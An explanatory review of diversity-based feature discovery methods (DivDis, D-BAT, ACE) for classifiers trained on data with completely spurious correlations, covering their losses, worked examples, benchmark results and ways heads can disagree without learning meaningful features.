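# The empirical record and failure modes of diversity-based feature discovery

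## What are these methods meant to do, and how is success measured?

Diversity-based feature discovery is a family of machine-learning methods for cases where the labelled examples fit more than one interpretation of the labels. The methods train several classifiers on the same labelled examples and reward them for making different predictions on unlabelled examples. If the classifiers learn to rely on different properties of the input, one of them may rely on the property the labellers had in mind. The main methods are DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate) and D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), both from 2022, and ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), from 2025.

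### One set of labels, two classifiers

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), the paper that introduced DivDis, gives the example of a collection of photographs that shows only cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could label every photograph correctly by recognising the animal, and another could do so by recognising the ground. Setting aside some of the labelled photographs as a test would not distinguish them, because both would pass. They would disagree only on photographs of a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

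The same thing happens in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier can score well on these images by detecting the drain, then do badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

From here on, the labelled photographs are called the source data. The target data come from the new setting where the classifier will have to work, and they are unlabelled during training. The animal is the intended feature and the ground is the spurious feature. The photographs alone don't determine which feature is intended, since the same collection could be used to train a terrain detector. The spurious correlation is complete when the two features coincide on every source example. Much of the earlier work on spurious features assumes that a few source examples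 break the pattern, and gives those examples extra weight in training. When the correlation is complete, there are no such examples, so any help in telling the features apart has to come from the target data.

How useful the target data can be depends on how often the two features give different labels there. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of target examples where this happens the mix rate. If 100 unlabelled photographs include 10 cows on sand and 15 camels on grass, the mix rate is 0.25. At a mix rate of 0 the target data are no help, because two classifiers could disagree there only if one of them contradicted both features. When cows and camels each appear equally often on grass and sand, the mix rate is 0.5 and the ground gives no information about the animal. At a mix rate of 1 the features always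 conflict. Some papers use the "spurious ratio", which is one minus the mix rate. The "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues describes the source data instead, and is 0 when the correlation there is complete.

### Why another random seed is not enough

Training many networks from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the examples) usually doesn't solve this problem. The networks tend to rely on the same feature, instead of some relying on the animal and others on the ground, because ordinary training strongly favors whichever feature is easier to learn. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

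Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made the idea precise in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by measuring a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. A feature whose two classes can be separated by one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in five bands, which takes four cuts. They then joined pairs of images, a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, so that either half was enough to predict the label. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half among the test images and left the other in place. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the digits and was essentially unchanged when they shuffled the vehicles, which showed that the networks used only the digits.

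In the synthetic datasets of Shah and colleagues, networks kept to the simplest feature even when noise had made it a worse predictor than the harder ones. Averaging several independently trained networks did not remove this preference. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) extended the test to collages of four images, each of which predicted the label on its own. They trained 32 ordinary models at a time, repeated this five times, and tried several popular regularisers. Every model used only the image of a digit and stayed at chance on the other three. Changing the seed changes where training starts, but does not weaken the preference for the easy feature.

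*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph pairs in which networks again relied mainly on the digit. Training also appeared to erase any traces of the harder feature in the random initial weights. If this is common, adding a second output to a trained network will often be too late to recover that feature.

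Training from different random seeds can fail to produce diverse networks even without simplicity bias. Lee and colleagues built a toy task with three informative inputs and found that independently trained networks all relied on roughly the same blend of the three, even though no single feature dominated.

### The training objective

If seeds do not produce variety, the training loss has to ask for it. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write DivDis and D-BAT as two cases of one objective. For K classifiers, or heads, it is

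$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} L_{\text{source}}(h_i)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} A_{\text{target}}(h_i,h_j)$$

The first sum is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fits every head to the source labels. The second sum is the disagreement loss, taken over all pairs of heads. Its term A is large when two heads make matching predictions on the target data. The weight α sets the trade-off between fitting the source labels and increasing disagreement. A head can be an output layer on a shared network, as in DivDis, or a separate network, as in D-BAT.

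The DivDis version of A, for two heads with predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, is

$$A(h_1,h_2)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,P(\hat y_1)\,P(\hat y_2)\big)+\lambda\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\hat y_i)\,\|\,P_0\big)$$

Here D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term is the mutual information between the heads. It compares how often each combination of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the heads' predictions were independent, and it is zero when they are. The second term compares each head's overall mix of predictions with an expected mix P₀, usually the class proportions in the source data. Without it, a head could reach zero mutual information by making the same prediction for every target image. DivDis trains all its heads together, and someone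 must then pick one using a few target labels or by inspection.

D-BAT scores each target image separately. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two heads assign to the first of two classes, then

$$A(h_1,h_2)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\Big[-\log\big(p_1(x)\,(1-p_2(x))+(1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the heads would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own predicted probabilities. It is near 1 when the heads confidently disagree, so the loss is near 0, and it approaches 0 when they confidently agree, so the loss grows without limit. With more than two classes, D-BAT groups them into two, the class that one head predicts and everything else. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), who devised D-BAT in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another. The first is an ordinary ERM model, and each later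 one is trained to disagree with the earlier ones on the target data. They had tried training the models simultaneously, but found this unstable and liable to lose the simplest solution, which may be the right one.

The D-BAT paper also proves that the idea works in an idealised case. Colour and shape each take two values, and both always match the label in the source data. The target data contain only the combinations missing from the source data, so colour and shape always conflict there. If the first model has learned to use colour alone, the second model that minimises the D-BAT loss uses shape alone. The proof depends on colour and shape conflicting in every target example, which amounts to a mix rate of 1.

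The two teams disagree about how to score a head that always gives the opposite answer to another. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because it treats a classifier and its exact opposite as fully dependent, which reflects that both rely on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues object to this property. When the features always conflict in the target data, the animal classifier is the exact opposite of the ground classifier, so mutual information gives the pair the worst possible score even though the method has succeeded. Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on the target data.

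An earlier method by Teney and colleagues needs no target data. At each training example, it penalises the alignment (the dot product) between the gradients of two classifiers' top scores with respect to their inputs. The penalty therefore applies when both classifiers respond to the same small changes in the input, even where their predictions are identical.

ACE was developed because the two main losses depend on the mix rate. Its loss encourages confident disagreement on only a chosen share of the target data.

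### The two losses on four images

A small calculation shows how the losses behave. The target data are four photographs: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. The mix rate is 0.5. The first head has learned to classify by the ground, and gives the label "cow" a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand. Its probabilities for "cow" on the four photographs, in that order, are therefore 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the second head has learned to classify by the animal, with the same confidence, its probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.

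For DivDis, averaging the product of the two heads' "cow" probabilities over the four images gives (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.25, the estimated frequency with which both heads answer "cow". Each head answers "cow" half the time, so independent heads would both do so with the same frequency, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other three combinations are also 0.25, so the mutual information is zero. For D-BAT, the probability of different answers is 0.18 on the cow on grass and the camel on sand, where both heads favor the same answer, and 0.82 on the two mixed photographs. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.715 and 0.198, and their average over the four images is 0.957.

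The table repeats the calculation for other candidate second heads. P₀ has equal shares of cows and camels, and the penalty is shown before weighting by λ.

| What the second head does | DivDis: mutual information | DivDis: penalty on constant answers | D-BAT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the ground head | 0.222 | 0 | 1.715 |
| Recognises the animal | 0 | 0 | 0.957 |
| Answers "cow" every time | 0 | 0.368 | 0.957 |
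| Reverses the ground head | 0.222 | 0 | 0.198 |

Both losses are higher for a copy of the ground head than for the animal head. DivDis needs its penalty because the constant head ties with the intended solution on mutual information alone. On these four images, D-BAT also scores the constant head and the animal head equally, and its loss is lowest for the head that reverses the ground classifier. That head calls a cow on grass a camel, which contradicts the source labels, so the two parts of the D-BAT objective conflict here. Removing the two photographs on which ground and animal agree changes the ranking. The D-BAT loss of the animal head falls to 0.198, while its mutual information with the ground head rises from 0 to 0.222.

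Confidence also matters. If both heads were completely certain, a copy would have a mutual information of log 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for two binary predictions. Its D-BAT loss would be infinite, and certain agreement on a single image would be enough to make it infinite.

### The test sets

Most experiments draw on a handful of datasets, some of them artificial.

The image pairs are the most controlled datasets. Shah and colleagues introduced MNIST-CIFAR, which has 50,000 training images. In these, a handwritten zero from the MNIST collection always appears with a car from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a one always appears with a truck. MNIST-FashionMNIST replaces the vehicles with coats and dresses, and is easier because its clothing is simpler to recognise than the vehicles in CIFAR-10. The digit is the spurious feature in both datasets. The target data normally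 combine the same classes at random, which gives a mix rate of 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried target images whose lower half shows classes absent from the source data, such as frogs and cats. Those images have no correct label, so the mix rate has no clear meaning for them.

Waterbirds is also a composite, though it looks more natural. It consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. The kind of bird is the intended feature. In 240 of the 4,795 training images, the background doesn't match the bird, so the correlation is about 95%. In the validation and test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Lee and colleagues made a harder version, Waterbirds-CC (for complete correlation), by deleting the 240 exceptions from the source data and using the original validation images, without their labels, as target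 data.

They treated two other collections in the same way. CelebA holds over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 annotated attributes each. The usual benchmark asks for hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature, but the CelebA-CC tasks use four other pairs:

- an open mouth, with lipstick as the spurious feature
- attractiveness, with smiling
- wavy hair, with high cheekbones
- heavy make-up, with big lips

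These tasks test whether a method can separate two annotated attributes. Treating one attribute in each pair as the true meaning of the labels and the other as an accident is somewhat arbitrary. MultiNLI contains 206,175 sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so a classifier can classify many pairs correctly by looking for them. In the source data of MultiNLI-CC, this shortcut always gives the correct label.

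Camelyon17 and Office-Home are a different kind of benchmark, because the images change between source and target but nobody has named a second feature that coincides with the label. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The source data are 455,954 labelled images, and the test images come from a hospital that contributed none of them. Office-Home has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles; Pagliardini and colleagues train on product photographs and clip art and test on real-world photographs. Higher accuracy on these benchmarks is limited evidence that a method has discovered a second feature. On Camelyon17, for example, unlabelled images from new hospitals can also help a classifier in other ways.

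### What counts as success

The papers report several different measures, and a method can look good on one and poor on another.

Disagreement between heads on the target data is the easiest measure to compute, because it needs no labels. It is also close to what training optimises, so a high value mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. Benoit and colleagues proved that high disagreement does not guarantee that any head is accurate. For any set of n target examples with two classes, there exist 2n − 1 labellings such that every two agree on at most half the examples and none is correct on more than half. For the four photographs above, seven such labellings are: always "cow", always "camel", the ground, the ground reversed, the animal reversed, "cow" whenever animal and ground match, and the reverse of that. Every pair differs on at least two photographs, and none of the seven identifies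 the animal correctly in more than two. A network flexible enough to assign any labels to unseen images could in principle produce such a set.

Average accuracy on labelled target data is the familiar alternative, but it depends on the mix rate. A head that uses only the ground to classify the animal scores 50% when the mix rate is 0.5 and 90% when it is 0.1. Worst-group accuracy removes this dependence. Researchers divide the test data into groups by class and spurious feature (four groups for cows and camels), compute the accuracy in each, and report the lowest. The ground-only head then scores zero at any mix rate above zero, provided that the test data include some example of each conflict. The two measures can differ widely. On ordinary Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues found that ERM reached 84.7% on average and 51.1% in the worst group. More recently, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation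 Sensitivity at Convergence*, measured worst-group accuracy on the same data at 57.3% for a standard model and 85.8% for one trained with access to the true groups.

Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. It is measured on a single group, so it is noisy from run to run, as Benoit and colleagues note of their Waterbirds-CC results. A score near 50% could mean that the head performs at chance on every image, or that it is right whenever the features agree and at chance only when they conflict. The measure also requires a named spurious feature, so the Camelyon17 and Office-Home results do not use it. Some papers omit it even where they could report it. The main D-BAT figures for Waterbirds, for example, are average accuracies, so they are not comparable with the worst-group figures for DivDis.

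Each of these accuracies is for a single head. Best-head accuracy uses the one that does best on the true target labels, though the papers select it in slightly different ways. Benoit and colleagues assume a perfect selector. Lee and colleagues usually label the 16 target images on which the heads differ most, while Pagliardini and colleagues use accuracy on labelled validation data, which has the same balance as the test data for the image pairs and Waterbirds. Best-head accuracy is a reasonable way to check whether training produced a good head, which any selection procedure needs. But it is an upper bound on the accuracy a user would get, and recognising the right head without such labels is a separate problem. It also makes large collections look better than they are. If 32 heads guess at random on 100 test images, the best will score about 60%. Teney and colleagues, who trained up to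 96 models at a time, reported the mean alongside the maximum for each collection and checked on a different dataset that the winning models were better.

Best-head accuracy also doesn't show what the other heads learned. If the aim is to recover both features, the natural test is to score both. Daniels and colleagues use test labels to match each head to one of the features, then measure how well the head predicts that feature. Their results on ordinary Waterbirds, where the correlation is strong but incomplete, show how much the choice of measure matters. The version of ACE in the table assumes a mix rate of at least 0.5.

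| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis and ACE classify the bird about equally well, and the three-point difference in the worst group is well within the spread between runs. On the background they are 18 points apart, so DivDis improved its bird classifier without also producing a clean background classifier. That may not matter to a user who wants only the bird, but it matters a lot for judging whether the method separates features or improves one classifier by some less direct route. The ERM models also already tracked the bird much better than the background, even though the background is supposedly the easier feature to learn, on this dataset with its 240 exceptions left in.

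Accuracy on both features can also mislead when papers report it as a single average. One perfect head and one that guesses at random average 75%. On test data with a mix rate of 0.1, two identical heads that both follow the ground score 100% on the ground and 90% on the animal. They average 95% even though no second feature has been found.

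## What did the original papers report?

Teney and colleagues posted the first of the three founding papers in May 2021. The DivDis and D-BAT papers followed in February 2022, each describing the other as concurrent work. Both were published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

### Many models and an informed choice

The method of Teney and colleagues trains many models without using target data. They tested it mainly on collages that combine a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph, each shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They trained between 8 and 96 models at a time and scored every model on four test sets. In each test set, the four images varied independently and the labels followed only one of them. For each test set, they used the test labels to select the best model and reported its score.

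Lee and colleagues later ran DivDis on the same collages and reported its results alongside the earlier ones. For each image in a collage, the upper bound comes from a model trained on data where only that image predicts the label. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Teney and colleagues, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
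| Teney and colleagues, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Ordinary models stay at chance on the last three columns, so both methods found features that ordinary models miss, though how well they did varies a lot by feature. Four DivDis heads covered about 63% of the distance from chance to the upper bound on house numbers, but only 18% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Sixteen models trained with the older gradient penalty method covered 45% on the photographs, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this method does better than DivDis on these collages when it uses up to 96 models.

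The older method was more fragile in other ways. When its 16 models shared all but their last layers, they learned only the digit. The same happened when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, while DivDis kept most of its accuracy. Individual scores also deserve some caution, because going from 8 to 16 models lowered the house-number score by 10 points in the original results but raised it by 16 in Lee and colleagues' implementation.

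Teney and colleagues also tested their method on two datasets of more natural images. One shows people doing activities such as climbing or fishing, in typical surroundings during training and unusual ones at test time. The other, PACS, tests whether a classifier trained on some visual styles, such as photographs and cartoons, works on another, such as sketches. The paper reports improvements over earlier methods on both. But the best model was again selected using the test labels, and on the activity images the researchers also tuned the weight of the gradient penalty on the test set. These results are therefore best read as evidence that the collection of trained models contained a good one. The researchers acknowledge that finding it requires extra information, and present the method as a way to postpone that need until after training.

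### DivDis when the features coincide completely

The simplest DivDis experiment uses points on a plane. The source points of one class fill the upper-left quadrant and those of the other class fill the lower-right, so either a vertical or a horizontal boundary separates them perfectly. The target points cover all four quadrants, which gives a mix rate of 0.5. Two heads first learned nearly the same boundary. After about 100 training steps, their mutual information began to fall and the boundaries diverged, until one head sorted the points by horizontal position and the other by vertical. The method still worked when Lee and colleagues added noise that made the intended boundary the harder one to fit.

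Pagliardini and colleagues examined a variant in which the target points lie only in the two quadrants missing from the source data, so the features always conflict. They fixed one classifier to the horizontal boundary and compared which second boundary minimized each loss. The D-BAT loss was lowest for the vertical boundary, as intended, but mutual information was lowest for a diagonal one, because a diagonal classifier agrees with the horizontal one on exactly half of the target points.

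When the digit and the vehicle coincided on every MNIST-CIFAR source example, DivDis classified the vehicle with over 75% accuracy, while ERM, Group DRO and JTT did no better than chance. Group DRO uses group labels on the training examples to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. JTT, introduced in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The gap between DivDis and the other methods closed as Lee and colleagues added source examples that broke the correlation. In their heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each DivDis head, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

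The same comparison on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Intended feature (spurious feature) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
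| Sentence relation (negation words) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did better in five of the six comparisons, most of them by a wide margin. On the sentence task, JTT matched DivDis on average accuracy, at 80.0% against 79.9%, but reached only 40.5% in the worst group, which shows why worst-group accuracy matters.

The baselines were weak, though, as Lee and colleagues say. Group DRO and JTT depend on source examples that break the correlation, and the source data had none. Neither method had access to the target data. Their low scores confirm that the tasks are hard for methods of that kind, but we can't infer from them how DivDis compares with other ways of using the same unlabelled images.

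The wavy-hair task is the exception, with DivDis scoring 17 points below Group DRO and also below ERM. A likely reason is that ERM had already learned mostly the intended feature, since a classifier that relied on cheekbones would have scored far below ERM's 71.9% in the worst group. In that case, a second head adds little, and training the heads to disagree can reduce accuracy.

Comparing DivDis with other two-model sets on Waterbirds-CC is more informative about the disagreement loss. A plain ensemble reached 34.8% accuracy in the worst group. Choosing the better of its two members with the DivDis selection procedure raised this only to 36.0%, so the selection step can't explain DivDis's 82.4%. DivDis still reached 77.5% without the penalty on constant answers, so most of the gain didn't depend on that penalty either. Lee and colleagues' implementation of the gradient penalty reached 33.4%,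 but it used two models, while the method's inventors had used 8 to 96. Pagliardini and colleagues also tested the gradient penalty with two classifiers, on pairs of digits, and found that it recovered neither feature well, though they add that it might need more classifiers.

### DivDis on standard benchmarks

The results are less one-sided on the original Waterbirds and CelebA data, where some source examples break the correlation and the older methods can work as designed. Lee and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy under two tuning rules. One chooses the training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, and the other uses average accuracy, which needs no group labels. They took the JTT figures from Liu and colleagues.

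| Dataset and tuning rule | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group labels available | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds, no group labels | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, group labels available | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA, no group labels | 40.6% | 55.0% |

When tuned with group labels, DivDis is about level with JTT on Waterbirds and 26 points behind it on CelebA, where it also trails the two other methods in the comparison. When tuned without them, it leads on both datasets. Its advantage on these benchmarks is therefore that it needs less information for tuning, which matters because someone who doesn't know the spurious feature cannot label the groups. But 55.0% is still poor in absolute terms, especially since DivDis had access to unlabelled target images and 16 target labels. The Waterbirds figures may also be hard to reproduce, since Daniels and colleagues later measured 67.7% for DivDis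 on that dataset.

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on chest X-rays, with the drain as the spurious feature. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis. Pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own predictions for unlabelled images, reached 0.721. For patients with a drain, the AUC hardly changed. The improvement is small but consistent with the chosen head relying less on the drain. Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled target data so that images with and without a drain were equally common, which required knowing which images contained drains.

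On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% on images from an unseen hospital, compared with 86.7% for NoisyStudent, the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. The figures for those five come from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). The comparison has no ERM baseline. The same paper reports 70.8% for plain ERM and 82.0% for ERM with random alterations to the training images, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal on this dataset. Without an ERM model trained the same way as DivDis, one can't tell how many points the disagreement loss added.

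The dataset itself is also a favorable choice. Sagawa and colleagues tested methods that use unlabelled data on eight datasets, and Camelyon17 was one of only two on which any of them clearly beat ordinary training. (They also list the 455,954 labelled images as the total for all five hospitals. Lee and colleagues give that number for the source data, which come from only three of them.)

### D-BAT with matching and mismatched target data

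Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether the target data have to resemble the test data, a question the DivDis paper mostly left aside. On five of their six datasets they trained D-BAT twice, once with unlabelled images like those in the test set and once with images of a different kind. The accuracies below are averages over the whole test set for the better of two models, as judged on labelled validation data.

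| Dataset | Images used for disagreement | ERM | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Same digits, random colours | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Coloured digits, 0 to 4 only | Digits 5 to 9, random colours | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | Same classes, paired at random | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit and clothing | Other kinds of clothing | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | Same classes, paired at random | 50.0% | 73.3% |
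| Digit and vehicle | Frogs, cats and other classes | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | Validation images | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home | Real-world photographs | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Office-Home | Artistic images | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | Images from the test hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Camelyon17 | Images from another hospital | 80.3% | 88.8% |

The clearest success was on the coloured digits. Every digit had its own colour in the source data, and ERM learned the colour and ignored the shape. D-BAT recovered the shape even when the models could disagree only on digits that never appeared in the source data. The result on clothing was similar. With vehicles, the harder feature, D-BAT's gain over ERM fell from 23 points to 8 when the target images were frogs and cats.

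Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the target images are easy to tell apart from the source images, the second model can learn to recognise the target images and disagree with the first model only on those, without using a new feature.

The gains on the more natural datasets are uneven. The Waterbirds improvement is under three points, and since the score is an average, the change in the worst group could be larger or smaller. On Office-Home, single models did not improve by more than the spread between runs. When the predictions of two models were averaged, D-BAT scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than ERM. The paper describes the improvement on all three natural datasets as significant, which seems generous for Office-Home.

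The 13-point gain on Camelyon17 is large, but its cause is uncertain. The best weight for the disagreement loss was α = 10⁻⁶, the smallest value that Pagliardini and colleagues tried on this dataset. At that weight, the gradient from any one target image, measured at the second model's output, is at most a millionth of the gradient from a badly misclassified source image. A term this small could still matter late in training, when the model fits nearly all of the source images, but it is hard to credit it with a gain of this size without more evidence. The second model also processes unlabelled images from a new hospital, which the ERM model never does, and that alone might help. Training with the same images and α set to zero would have separated the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

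Pagliardini and colleagues explain the small weight in two ways: large networks easily find shortcuts to disagreement, and strong pressure to disagree would make a second model err when the first is already mostly right. This is reasonable, but it also means that the method worked best on this dataset with almost no pressure to disagree.

D-BAT reached 88.8% and DivDis 90.4% when both methods used images from a hospital other than the test hospital. The difference is within the spread between runs, and the two teams' training procedures differed in other ways.

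D-BAT was also meant to make a group of models less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four models to classify five CIFAR-10 classes and to disagree on images from the other five, then tested them on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. An ordinary ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes fell only from 92% to 91.2%. This benefit doesn't depend on any model finding the intended feature, because disagreement of any kind lowers the averaged confidence.

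### What the designs left untested

Nearly all the DivDis and D-BAT results use two heads. The exceptions are a 20-head version of the toy problem, the four-head collages, and some larger D-BAT ensembles. Two heads suit a dataset with two features, but classes of real images can be separated in many more ways. The collages are the closest these papers came to that situation, and even with only four features, DivDis performed barely above chance on the hardest one.

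The controlled datasets were also unusually tidy. The researchers knew both features in advance, and the features often sat in different parts of the image, such as a digit above a vehicle or a bird in front of a background. Because they knew the features, the researchers could supply target data in which the two varied independently, or nearly so. Someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't arrange this or easily check whether the available images have the right mixture. The researchers had no such control on Camelyon17 and Office-Home, but neither dataset has a named second feature to score.

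Neither paper ran both DivDis and D-BAT on the same image dataset with the same network and target data, so researchers had only theory and toy problems for choosing between the two losses until Benoit and colleagues compared the methods directly in 2023.

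## How can two heads disagree without learning different meaningful features?

The losses in DivDis, D-BAT and ACE depend only on the heads' answers on target images and the confidence of those answers, not on the features behind them. A second head can therefore reach the same score by responding to the animal, the image's brightness or a single pixel, as long as each combination of the two heads' answers occurs in the same proportion.

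In the cows and camels example, suppose ordinary training has produced a ground head, which answers "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand. The source data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand. The target data contain all four combinations in equal numbers, so the mix rate is 0.5. The user wants the animal head, but several useless heads disagree with the ground head at least as often as the animal head does.

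### Reversing the answer

The crudest of these uses the same feature and gives the opposite answer.

| Photograph | In the source data? | Ground head | Inverted head | Animal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | cow | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | camel | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | No | camel | cow | cow |
| Camel on grass | No | cow | camel | camel |

The inverted head gives the opposite answer to the ground head on every photograph, yet both heads' answers depend only on the ground. Lee and colleagues call such a head an "adversary", and this is why they ask for independent answers instead of opposite ones.

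The inverted head also gets every source photograph wrong, which raises its source loss. Whether its total loss is still lower than the animal head's depends on the weight α. When each head gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, as in the earlier calculation, the D-BAT loss on the target photographs is 0.957 for the animal head and 0.198 for the inverted head, which is about 0.76 lower. The average loss on the source photographs is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for the animal head and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 for the inverted head, which is about 2.20 higher. The inverted head therefore has the lower total when α is above about 2.9, and this threshold falls towards 2 as the heads become more confident. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights between 10⁻⁶ and 1, which are below the threshold. Benoit and colleagues used a weight of 5 when they ran D-BAT on the image pairs.

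Benoit and colleagues also analysed D-BAT on points in a plane, with balanced target data, and concluded that its second classifier becomes the inverse of the first at any α. Their proof assumes that the classifiers are always certain, so a single agreement on a target point makes the disagreement loss infinite. The conclusion is too strong if the source loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice, because a certain mistake on a source point then makes the source loss infinite as well. But their experiments with less certain classifiers showed a similar failure. With balanced target data, both a linear classifier and a small neural network trained with D-BAT misclassified source points. This failure is easy to notice because accuracy on the source data collapses.

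### Detecting the dataset

A head can keep its source accuracy and still reverse its answers on the target data if something in each image shows which dataset the image came from. For example, if one camera took all the source photographs and another, which leaves a faint tint, took all the target ones, the head can reverse its answers only when the tint is present.

| Photograph | Camera | Ground head | Dataset-detecting head |
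|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Source | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | Source | camel | camel |
| Cow on grass | Target | cow | camel |
| Camel on sand | Target | camel | cow |
| Cow on sand | Target | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | Target | cow | camel |

This head fits every source label and contradicts the ground head on every target photograph, so it achieves the lowest possible value of the D-BAT objective without any information about the animal. It is right only on target photographs where animal and ground conflict, so its accuracy on the target data equals the mix rate. At a mix rate of 1 it would get a perfect score, and more test images of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but a photograph of a cow on grass taken with the second camera would.

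The D-BAT proof that the second model switches from colour to shape does not cover this case, because it assumes inputs that consist only of colour and shape, and real images contain much more. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a model can take the shortcut of detecting which dataset an image comes from. They give this as one reason why their larger networks, the ResNets, needed much smaller values of α than LeNet, a small network from the 1990s.

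They had a related problem when they tried to work without a target dataset. For points in a plane, they could create target examples by moving each source point slightly in the direction that most increased the disagreement between two models. This doesn't work for images and deep networks, because a tiny change to the pixels is usually enough to make two networks disagree, whatever features they use.

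DivDis gives this head a bad score because its target answers are the ground head's answers reversed. ACE does not, because its loss has no penalty for disagreement outside the chosen share of target images. Daniels and colleagues raise this concern about one of their own applications, in which all the target examples were harder than the source examples. They suggest that a shift across the whole target set makes heads more likely to disagree even where the true features agree.

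### Flipping on an irrelevant attribute

Two heads can also be independent without learning different meaningful features. For example, a hypothetical head, not reported in any experiment, could copy the ground head's predictions on source photographs. On target photographs, it would copy those predictions when the picture is dim and reverse them when the picture is bright.

| Target photograph | Ground head | Brightness-flipping head |
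|---|---|---|
| Dim, on grass | cow | cow |
| Bright, on grass | cow | camel |
| Dim, on sand | camel | camel |
| Bright, on sand | camel | cow |

If these four kinds of photograph are equally common, each combination of answers occurs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is zero. Both heads answer "cow" half the time, so the DivDis penalty on constant answers is also zero. If brightness is unrelated to animal or ground, the head identifies the animal correctly 50% of the time at any mix rate.

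The head has to distinguish target photographs from source photographs, but this can be easy. If all the source photographs are dim, the rule "go by the ground, and reverse the answer in bright pictures" fits every source label without a separate detector.

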